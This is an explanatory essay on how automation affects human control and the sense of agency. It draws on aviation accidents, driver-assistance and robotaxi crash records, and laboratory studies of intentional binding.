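These pilots also lost control at the execution level, but they had not delegated the choice that caused the loss, because people can only delegate what they know they are handing over. They knew where they wanted to go and could feel the aircraft moving against their inputs, whereas the Asiana crew had been wrongly confident. They could have stopped it with a pair of switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor. On the previous flight, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used those switches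 and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

Boeing assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds and did not test repeated activations in the simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Investigators also found weaknesses in how the Lion Air crew communicated and flew the aircraft, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*.

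Boeing explained MCAS to airlines after the first crash, but that was not enough to prevent a second less than five months later. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the trim motor, but at their high speed the force of the air made the manual trim wheel almost impossible to turn. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS acts only if two sensors agree, acts once rather than repeatedly, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counter with the column.

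### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper largely about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automatic system fails. It is often the hardest part of the job, and the person gets little practice because the system does the routine work.

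The other main task left to people is watching the system, which they do badly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and when the controller can no longer do so, the person takes over a system that is already in trouble.

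Berberian and colleagues attribute the out-of-the-loop problem to declining vigilance, too much trust in systems that rarely fail, and a weaker understanding of what is happening. They suspect that a reduced feeling of control also contributes, and they tested this idea in experiments with a simulated autopilot. The Asiana crash suggests that restoring this feeling is not a cure, since a pilot can feel in control and still be out of the loop.

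Air France 447 fits Bainbridge's argument better than Asiana 214 or Lion Air 610 does, because its pilots had to take over suddenly and had little relevant practice. The Asiana pilots were already flying by hand and had failed to monitor one part of the automation. The Lion Air pilots could not have monitored MCAS, because nobody had told them about it. A better-practised crew might still have coped for longer.

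### Which skills fade

Bainbridge's argument implies that pilots will lose skills that automation takes over. To test which skills they lose, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer's route, although all had trained extensively in both.

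| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keep to the assigned speed on arrival, fully automated | 4 of 48 assignments |
| Keep to the assigned speed on arrival, without autopilot or flight director | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Stay on course on arrival, without autopilot or flight director | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the correct final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
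| Fly the correct heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Reach the point for abandoning a landing, and recognise it | 7 of 16 pilots |

The pilots could still scan their instruments and steer reasonably well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation exercise without any of the errors the researchers recorded.

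The researchers also made every airspeed indicator give false readings, much as the ice had done on flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off between four and 13 times.

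Mind-wandering may explain some of this. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. This fits the idea that people lose a skill when they stop following what the machine is doing, but it could also be that less skilled pilots follow the machine less.

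The study was small and did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much each skill had declined. Nor does it show that pilots keep their hand-flying skills without practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing without the usual guidance, and found that their level of practice and training affected their performance. Casner and colleagues themselves recommend more practice without the flight director, because following its crossbars probably doesn't maintain pilots' instrument-scanning skills.

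### What pilots still need to be able to do

These cases suggest a fairly short list of hands-on flying skills that airlines cannot let pilots lose. Pilots must be able to hold a safe pitch and power setting without airspeed readings, recognise a stall and lower the nose, notice that speed is falling and add power, and disconnect any system that is moving the controls against them. Each action is simple, but it is hard to recognise within seconds which one is needed, often with alarms sounding and instruments disagreeing.

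Regulators have asked airlines to help pilots keep these abilities. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path also recommends training and policies that maintain manual skills. The European regulator issued similar advice in 2013. Airlines do not have to follow any of this guidance, and an airline that discourages hand-flying may have a reason. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots kept to their speeds less well on arrival when they steered by hand, although the difference was not statistically significant.

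Ordinary flights also give pilots little chance to practise flying by hand at cruising altitude. Aircraft there may pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another, so crews normally rely on the autopilot to hold their height, which is why the FAA's 2013 alert suggested practising outside that airspace. The Air France copilots needed to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they would have had to learn to do so in a simulator.

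Since 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to provide simulator training in flying without reliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall. It estimated that the full rule, which also covers other training, would cost the industry $274 million to $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million. Repeating the same exercises may waste some of that money. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar faults. Training for surprise needs more variety, which takes more simulator time and instructor work.

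Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. The BEA notes that after initial training, a pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career.

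## Drivers who hand over steering and braking

Airline pilots train for autopilot failures, but a driver can use automatic steering and braking on the way home from the dealer without any training. Drivers also have less time to recover. The Air France crew had about four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea, while a driver whose car drifts towards a barrier may have two seconds.

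### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

In simplified form, SAE International's scale for cars divides the work like this:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the car cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car does both | Driver | Driver |
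| 3 | Car, in certain conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Car, in certain conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, in all conditions | Car | Car |

Adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep a distance from the one in front, is at Level 1. Ordinary cruise control only holds a fixed speed, so it is too simple to count as Level 1. IIHS is a research institute funded by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts General Motors' and Ford's hands-free motorway systems at Level 2 and the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, at Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

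The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it. A Level 2 car may go for months without a mistake, yet its driver must watch the road the whole time. Blame for a crash is a legal question that the levels don't settle. A driver using a Level 2 system is normally still the driver in law. Level 3 is more complicated because the driving passes back and forth between the person and the car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised system is in charge, but they must still take over when the car signals them to.

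The woman with the hospital appointment could travel in three ways, and she would choose the hospital in all of them. With adaptive cruise control, she sets a speed and a gap, and the car works the pedals. She still steers, which gives her a reason to keep looking at the road. In a Level 2 car, she hands over steering as well, but she must keep watching and be ready to brake or steer at any moment. In a robotaxi, she gives the address and can go to sleep.

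### Confidence at the wheel

Drivers tend to feel more in control than they are. Psychologists call this the *illusion of control*, a term Ellen Langer introduced in 1975 for expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. Frank McKenna applied it to driving in 1993. *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors* (Doğan, 2006) reports that McKenna asked some people how likely they were to have an accident as a driver, and others how likely they were to have one as a passenger. People thought they were safer than average as drivers but about average as passengers. McKenna concluded that their optimism came from believing they could handle whatever happened.

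That may not be the whole explanation. As Doğan recounts, Peter Harris and Wendy Middleton found in 1994 that people's estimates of risk also depended on whose risk they were judging. People rated their own risk lowest, an acquaintance's higher, and a typical student's highest. But control does seem to matter. In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen combined 27 samples and found that people were more optimistic about events they thought they could control.

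Feeling in control may also affect how people drive. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers videos filmed from a driver's viewpoint. They told half to imagine that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, report that, in this experiment, the imaginary drivers wanted to go 9.97 km/h faster than the car in the video, and the imaginary passengers 6.32 km/h faster. The groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, when they would overtake, or how small a gap they would pull into. The evidence for extra risk-taking is therefore limited to a speed difference of under 4 km/h between groups who were watching videos rather than driving.

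Starkey and Charlton tested the idea on real roads in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route, 10 rode along it as passengers and 14 watched videos of it. At 13 places on the route, each person rated how unsafe they felt from 1 to 10. Drivers gave the lowest ratings on average and video watchers the highest, although the difference between drivers and passengers fell just short of statistical significance. Drivers may have given lower ratings because they felt in control, or because driving left them less attention for hazards. The passengers were also judging a researcher's driving rather than their own.

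These studies all involved ordinary cars. A person supervising a Level 2 car still sits behind a wheel and pedals, and may keep a driver's confidence that she would react in time, even though she isn't using the skill behind that confidence.

### When drivers stop feeling that they drive

Researchers have also worried that drivers may stop feeling in control. In a 2019 review, Wen Wen and colleagues at the University of Tokyo asked when this happens in partly automated cars. They argued that when a driver and a machine share the steering, the car rarely moves exactly as the driver would expect from her own hand movements, so her feeling of control must depend more broadly on whether the car does what she intends. If she loses that feeling, she will pay less attention, since people more closely monitor things they control. She may then treat a Level 2 car as if it were at Level 3 and wait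 for a warning that it was never designed to give.

Some experiments fit this account. Yun and colleagues put people in a driving simulator that took over the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Even with this occasional help, they felt significantly less in control than when they drove unaided. Jammes and colleagues found that drivers, especially older ones, took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. The delay may have little to do with felt control, because a foot resting on the floor takes longer to reach the pedal.

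Wen and colleagues did not say where the threshold lies, and it would be hard to measure. Asking drivers how much control they feel interrupts the driving, and measuring intentional binding requires a delay between an action and its effect, which is undesirable in steering. Wen and colleagues proposed that cars should infer what the driver intends and help the driver do it, instead of taking over completely.

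This might make drivers more attentive. But a driver whose car always does what she wants has very little to correct, and she may become as complacent as the Asiana pilots were about their speed.

Even drivers who keep watching the road may not react in time. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an object in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object, a car or a bag, while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected their own car to avoid it.

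### Tempe: a paid supervisor

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a car that would need no driver, but Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. A Level 2 driver has the same task, but Vasquez was paid to do it.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision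 was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait for a second at this point to prevent needless emergency braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg and began to brake only after the impact. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

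They also blamed Uber for how it had set up her job. The company had cut the crew of each car from two to one the previous autumn and rarely checked recordings of what its operators were doing. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In most of the simulations Volvo later ran, that braking prevented the collision.

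Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could take over the steering and brakes at any time, so formally she had as much control as any driver. But to use that control, she had to stay alert through long stretches when she did not need to steer or brake, which Bainbridge said people do badly.

### Tesla: drivers who had time to react

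Vasquez's job was to supervise a prototype, but millions of people have bought cars that need the same supervision. Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang died when his Tesla left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The Safety Board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of the lane and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had veered towards the same spot before. The Board also criticised Tesla for checking drivers' attention by detecting force on the steering wheel.

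In an investigation closed in April 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In more than half of the crashes with enough detail to tell, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls on driver attention were too weak for what the system let people do.

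Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update. Crashes continued, so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The crashes show that having several seconds to act is of little use to drivers who have stopped expecting to intervene. They don't show how often Autopilot fails per mile, because the regulator counted failures, not safe journeys.

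Courts have had to divide responsibility between drivers and carmakers. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the blame for a fatal crash to a driver who had reached for a dropped phone while Autopilot was on, and one-third to Tesla, which said it would appeal. This split seems a reasonable description of a Level 2 journey, in which the driver is responsible for steering that the company designed.

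### Robotaxis in 2026

A robotaxi removes this problem because the person inside has no part in the driving. Waymo runs more than 4,000 of them in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026.

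By the end of June, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95%. The company bases the human figure on police records of crashes on similar roads in the same cities, excluding freeways. It adjusts this figure upward for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It makes no such adjustment for unreported serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

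The calculation is Waymo's own, but IIHS reached a similar result independently. Its researchers took crash reports that companies had to file from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation off. They then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if it set off an airbag, but not if someone just complained of pain and then left the scene. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

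*Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, despite the concern that cautious driving might cause other people to run into them. Waymo's cars also hit others from behind 91% less often.

Waymo's injury figures probably make it look somewhat safer than it is. Hubbard notes that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This affects the IIHS figures less, because they include crashes without injuries. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may largely show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a separate estimate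 of fatal crashes. The results apply only to Waymo, because its competitors do not publish their mileage.

### What a robotaxi rider can change

Most people who have never used a robotaxi distrust them. In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten said they would be afraid. The number of robotaxi rides in California suggests that many people overcome this distrust or never felt it. But these riders chose to use robotaxis, and a person can trust a car without feeling in control of it.

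During a trip, a Waymo rider can change the destination in the app, ask the car to pull over, or call a support worker, but she cannot steer or brake. If she asks to pull over, the car decides where it is safe to stop. Support staff don't drive the car either. In a confusing situation, the car can send a question to a remote worker and take the answer into account. The company also decides where the cars may go. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, so riders could not choose the freeway.

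These powers are adequate as long as the car responds. Around the end of 2024, a Waymo in Arizona kept circling a car park with a passenger, Mike Johns, who was trying to catch a flight. He had chosen the destination and had a support worker on the phone, but it still took minutes to stop the circling. A year later, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymos sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that some cars blocked the road while they waited.

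A screen in a Waymo robotaxi shows riders the road users the car has detected and the path it plans to take. Salandy Brown and Osborn (2019), in *The Human Agency Driverless Cars Must Preserve*, would expect riders to value this. For a carmaker, they studied 32 people's daily travel and watched others use machines such as surgical robots and automated tractors. They concluded that people want to see what automation is doing and be able to step in. They had no rides in driverless cars to observe, so their conclusion about robotaxis is a guess based on other machines. The screen meets only the first wish, since a rider can see that the car is about to turn the wrong way but cannot turn the wheel.

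### Is supervising worse than driving or riding?

As a division of labour, a Level 2 car is probably worse than both an ordinary car with cruise control and a robotaxi. A driver using cruise control will leave her lane if she looks away for long, so steering keeps her involved, although she may brake more slowly than she would without cruise control. A robotaxi rider can look away because her safety doesn't depend on her. In a Level 2 car, safety depends on the driver's attention, but the car takes over most of the tasks that would keep her attentive.

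It is less clear whether more people crash as a result. Robotaxis drive mostly on city streets that their makers have mapped in detail, while people use Level 2 systems mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer for everyone, so a ratio of the two groups' crashes would be meaningless. Crash reports also omit the times when a Level 2 driver saw a mistake coming and corrected it.

Defenders of assisted driving can also say that it should be compared with real drivers, who get tired, drink and look at their phones even without automation. A car that keeps its lane while its driver glances at a message may save her life. Tesla has reported far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than the national average. But most of those miles are on motorways, in fairly new cars, and the transport researcher Noah Goodall found that adjusting for road type and driver age removed most or all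 of the apparent benefit. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond what their other safety features did.

Those other features have a much better record. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the one in front, according to earlier work by the same institute. It acts only when the driver has failed to brake, whereas at Level 2 the car drives and the person is supposed to catch its failures. The argument that assistance can prevent crashes is therefore strong, but it mostly supports machines that back up drivers. A carmaker that wants people to watch over the machine has to keep them ready to brake within a second or two, and Victor's experiments suggest that making them look at the road is not enough.

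## Laboratory tests of felt control under automation

Researchers can measure felt control more easily in a laboratory than on the road, because they can automate a task one step at a time and check how people feel after each step. They ask people to rate their control, which measures the judgement of agency. For the immediate feeling, they use intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. If people feel in control as long as they are pursuing their goal, neither measure should change much when a machine takes over the details.

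### Avoiding another aircraft

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow a set path. When another aircraft got in the way, the computer circled it in red. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the volunteer estimated the delay.

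The researchers automated the three steps in stages:

| Version | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Volunteer | Volunteer | Volunteer |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Volunteer | Volunteer |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Volunteer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Volunteers did nine trials with each version and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The fully automatic version had no button to press, so they timed the delay from a light and sound that signalled when the computer engaged the heading.

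With each increase in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. The effect size, measured as partial eta squared, was 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the variation linked to automation divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Both effects are large, but with only 13 volunteers the true effects could be a good deal smaller.

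The first three versions are the most informative, because the volunteer pressed the same button in each and waited for the same message. Binding still weakened when the computer chose the heading, and weakened further when it also entered the heading. Berberian and colleagues infer that choosing and planning contribute to felt control, as well as seeing the expected result. The volunteers' goal was always to avoid the other aircraft, so having a constant goal did not keep their felt control steady.

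Their actual control did not fall in the same way, because they could refuse the heading in every version except full automation. In the first three versions, the aircraft did not turn until the volunteer pressed the button, even if the volunteer had neither chosen nor entered the heading.

Attention may also explain the delay estimates, since a volunteer with less to do can pay more attention to the passing of time, which tends to make a delay seem longer. The ratings are harder to explain this way, but the volunteers knew which steps they had performed and could have based their answers on that knowledge rather than on a feeling of control. The two measures correlated strongly within each person, at −0.84 on average, but each correlation rested on only four pairs of numbers, and any two measures that changed steadily with automation would have produced a similar figure.

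Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, found a similar decline among 180 people in a simpler online task. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, another pressed it after an alert from the computer, and a third watched the computer act. A tone followed 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and participants reproduced the delay by pressing the spacebar twice. On average, the group that acted freely made the delay 29 milliseconds too short, the group that waited for an alert made it 31 milliseconds too long, and the group that watched the computer made it 84 milliseconds too long.

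An alert was therefore enough to weaken binding, even though people still pressed the key themselves. Mental effort also affected binding. People who responded to the alert while remembering two letters were almost accurate on average, but those remembering eight made the delay 61 milliseconds too long. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation, which was about 400 milliseconds in each of the three groups.

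### When help with pointing becomes too much

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, varied how much a computer helped with a single movement, whereas in the aircraft task the computer took over whole steps. Volunteers moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to one of two green targets, on the left or the right. They chose the target and when to start, but then had to hit it as quickly and accurately as possible. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the hit, and the volunteers then estimated the delay.

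The computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearest target, as though the target had gravity. At the mild and medium settings, it did so only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high setting, the pointer flew to the target once it had left the starting area, even if the person stopped moving. The researchers analysed results from 24 people, each of whom did 36 trials at every level:

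| Help from the computer | Strength setting | Average error in judging the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | 3 | −16.3 milliseconds |
| Medium | 6 | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | 9 | +4.5 milliseconds |

Coyle and colleagues had expected felt control to decline gradually, but mild help made almost no difference to binding, and the only significant change between neighbouring levels was from mild to medium. That change had a Cohen's *d* of about 0.63 (the average change divided by how much the change varied between people). The overall effect of help was much smaller than the effect of automation in the aircraft task, with a partial eta squared of about 0.11 by the same kind of calculation.

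The volunteers chose the target at every level and the computer took over only part of the execution, but binding still weakened. This is the clearest evidence from the three experiments against the idea that choosing a goal is enough to preserve the immediate feeling of control. However, the choice was trivial, since the researchers had told the volunteers that the targets did not differ.

Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help up to some point without reducing felt control. They tested only four settings, so they could not tell a sudden threshold from a steep decline somewhere between settings 3 and 6. Any threshold would also depend on the software, so a designer could not use their result to decide how strongly a car should correct its driver's steering.

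The researchers asked people only whether they had noticed any problems, not how much control they felt. The answers suggested that people were aware of the help even at the mild level. If so, people can know that a machine is guiding their movements and still show as much binding as when they move unaided.

In another experiment in the same work, the computer gave no help. Eighteen volunteers triggered a beep by pressing a button or tapping their own arm, and the beep always came 250 milliseconds later. Total binding averaged 43 milliseconds with the button and 109 with the arm. Binding more than doubled even though the volunteers had the same actual control over the beep in both cases.

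### Giving a signal to another person

People often delegate by telling someone else to act, which neither the aircraft task nor the pointing task involved. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied a very simple version of this with pairs of volunteers sitting side by side. The leader could press a key at any time, and a tone sounded 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The follower then pressed another key as quickly as possible. One of the two estimated the gap either between the leader's press and the tone or between the tone and the follower's press. They swapped roles halfway through.

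In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both the gap before the tone (Cohen's *d* = 0.36) and the gap before the follower's press (*d* = 0.33). In the second, with 23 people in the analysis, the follower's key also produced a tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the gap before the follower's press (*d* = 0.55), but leaders and followers hardly differed on the gap between that press and the follower's tone (*d* = 0.10).

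Leaders therefore seemed to feel some control over the follower's key press, but not over the tone it produced. Even followers showed no sign of binding between their own key press and the tone, perhaps because they were acting on someone else's signal.

The evidence is fairly weak. Leaders gave significantly shorter estimates overall in both experiments, but all four significant comparisons for particular gaps used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Three of the four would not have reached the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Pfister and colleagues also note that leaders could choose when to act while followers could not, and that this freedom might explain the leaders' binding. The final tone may have come too long after the leader's press, with too many events in between.

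Pfister and colleagues also gave the volunteers in the second experiment a questionnaire loosely based on action identification theory. Leaders often described the follower's press as a reaction to their signal, which suggests they saw it as an effect of their own action. However, followers had no choice about what to do. A manager might feel much less in control when an employee misunderstands an instruction or has a better idea.

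### Giving an instruction to a computer

In an October 2026 preprint, Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. They ran both studies online because pandemic restrictions kept volunteers out of the laboratory when the work began.

In Study 1, volunteers pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved that way. In half the trials, volunteers gave a specific instruction by pressing an arrow key. In the rest, they gave a general one by pressing the spacebar, and the computer picked a direction at random.

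After adjustment for the length of each gap, the 35 people in the analysis underestimated the time between their key press and the beep and overestimated the time between the voice and the square's movement. Their error for the gap between the beep and the voice was close to zero. Choosing the direction made no difference to binding.

Didion and colleagues had misgivings about this study. They had kept its procedure close to Pfister and colleagues' to allow comparison, but the procedure was complicated and, unlike most software, the computer responded to the beep rather than directly to the person. It also made no difference to the volunteers where the square went.

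Study 2 dealt with both problems. The researchers removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost-shaped game character that won or lost 10 points by moving left or right. The voice played 300 to 700 milliseconds after the key press, and the character moved 200 to 600 milliseconds after that. Volunteers again used either an arrow key or the spacebar. Those who could choose the direction chose the winning one in 99% of trials, so they had understood the game and wanted to win.

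For the 47 people analyzed, the adjusted error averaged −42 milliseconds between key press and voice, which indicates binding, and +31 milliseconds between voice and movement, which did not differ significantly from zero. The difference between these averages was large, with a partial eta squared of about 0.62, calculated from the reported test result. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome.

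Again, choosing the direction had no significant effect on binding, but it clearly affected ratings. People who had chosen the direction with an arrow key mostly said they had caused the character to move, while people who had pressed the spacebar mostly said they had not, whether they won or lost points. Pressing the spacebar had also set the character moving.

Didion and colleagues say that people judged themselves to have caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. The ratings support the claim about specific instructions. But the researchers could not test whether meaning made a difference, because they collected no ratings in Study 1, where the outcome was meaningless. They also acknowledge that a few points in a simple game may be a poor guide to remote surgery or a personal assistant that acts on someone's behalf.

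The finding that people felt no agency over the outcome is less certain than it sounds, partly because the scores were adjusted for the length of each gap. After this adjustment, scores average roughly zero across all the gaps, so a score near zero means that people judged a gap about as they judged the rest, not that they judged it accurately. Didion and colleagues say that the unadjusted errors in Study 1 followed a similar pattern, but the safer conclusion is that binding was weaker for the outcome than for the voice.

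The researchers also measured the time from the computer's voice to the outcome, rather than from the person's key press. They did not test whether people felt that the character moved sooner after their instruction than it really did, which would have tested felt control over the outcome more directly.

### Does binding measure agency or belief about causes?

Binding for the computer's voice was about as strong when the computer picked the spoken direction at random as when the person chose it. In the random case, the person knew that pressing the spacebar would make the computer speak, but not which direction it would say. If binding measured control, it should have been stronger when the person chose the direction. The result is what we would expect if binding measured only the belief that one event caused another.

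Psychologists have argued over these two interpretations for years. In *Causal binding of actions to their effects* (Buehner and Humphreys, 2009), volunteers anticipating a stimulus responded as though less time had passed before stimuli they had produced than before others that were equally predictable and came after the same interval. The researchers concluded that experiencing one event as the cause of another makes the time between them seem shorter, an effect called binding. But the volunteers had also produced the stimuli intentionally. Buehner's *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) reported binding with mechanical causes as well, so binding does not require an intentional action.

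*Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) challenges the link between binding and agency even more directly. In virtual reality, people pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it by replaying their own earlier movements, or saw it go down on its own. Binding was just as strong when people watched the hand as when they pressed the button, and weaker when the button moved on its own. But in a follow-up experiment, people reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand. Suzuki and colleagues argue that the brain draws together sights, sounds and touches that seem to share a cause, and that researchers who want to link binding to agency must show an effect beyond this.

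That result has not held up well. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, noticed that people's estimates in Suzuki and colleagues' data drifted towards the middle of the range, as often happens when short and long delays come in random order. This could have hidden a difference between acting and watching. They ran a similar experiment with 26 people but grouped delays of the same length together. The delays averaged 467 milliseconds, and people's estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 308 when the button moved on its own and 335 when they watched the virtual hand.

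The difference between pressing and watching was large (*d* = 1.06). Wiesing and Zimmermann then returned to a random order, expecting the difference to shrink, but people still showed more binding when they pressed the button. A direct replication also failed to reproduce the original findings. These results support a role for intention, but they do not explain why people estimated longer delays when they watched the hand than when the button moved on its own. People underestimated the delay in all three conditions, so an underestimate alone is not a sign of agency.

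*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains how a belief about causes, without any intention, could make a voluntary press and a tone seem closer together and an involuntary twitch and a tone seem further apart. Haggard found the second effect in an experiment with magnetic pulses, which people can cite as evidence that binding reflects intention. Suppose that people expect a cause and its effect to be about 200 milliseconds apart and shift what they sense towards that figure. If they sense a voluntary press almost on time, a real gap of 250 milliseconds shrinks towards 200. If they sense an unexpected twitch 100 milliseconds late, the same gap first seems to be 150 milliseconds, then stretches towards 200.

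Binding and ratings can also produce different results in the same people. In the first experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), another virtual-reality study, people reported more agency when they moved actively than when something else moved them. But they did not show more binding, and the two measures did not correlate at any of the three delays. The measures might capture different kinds of felt control, or binding might not capture felt control at all.

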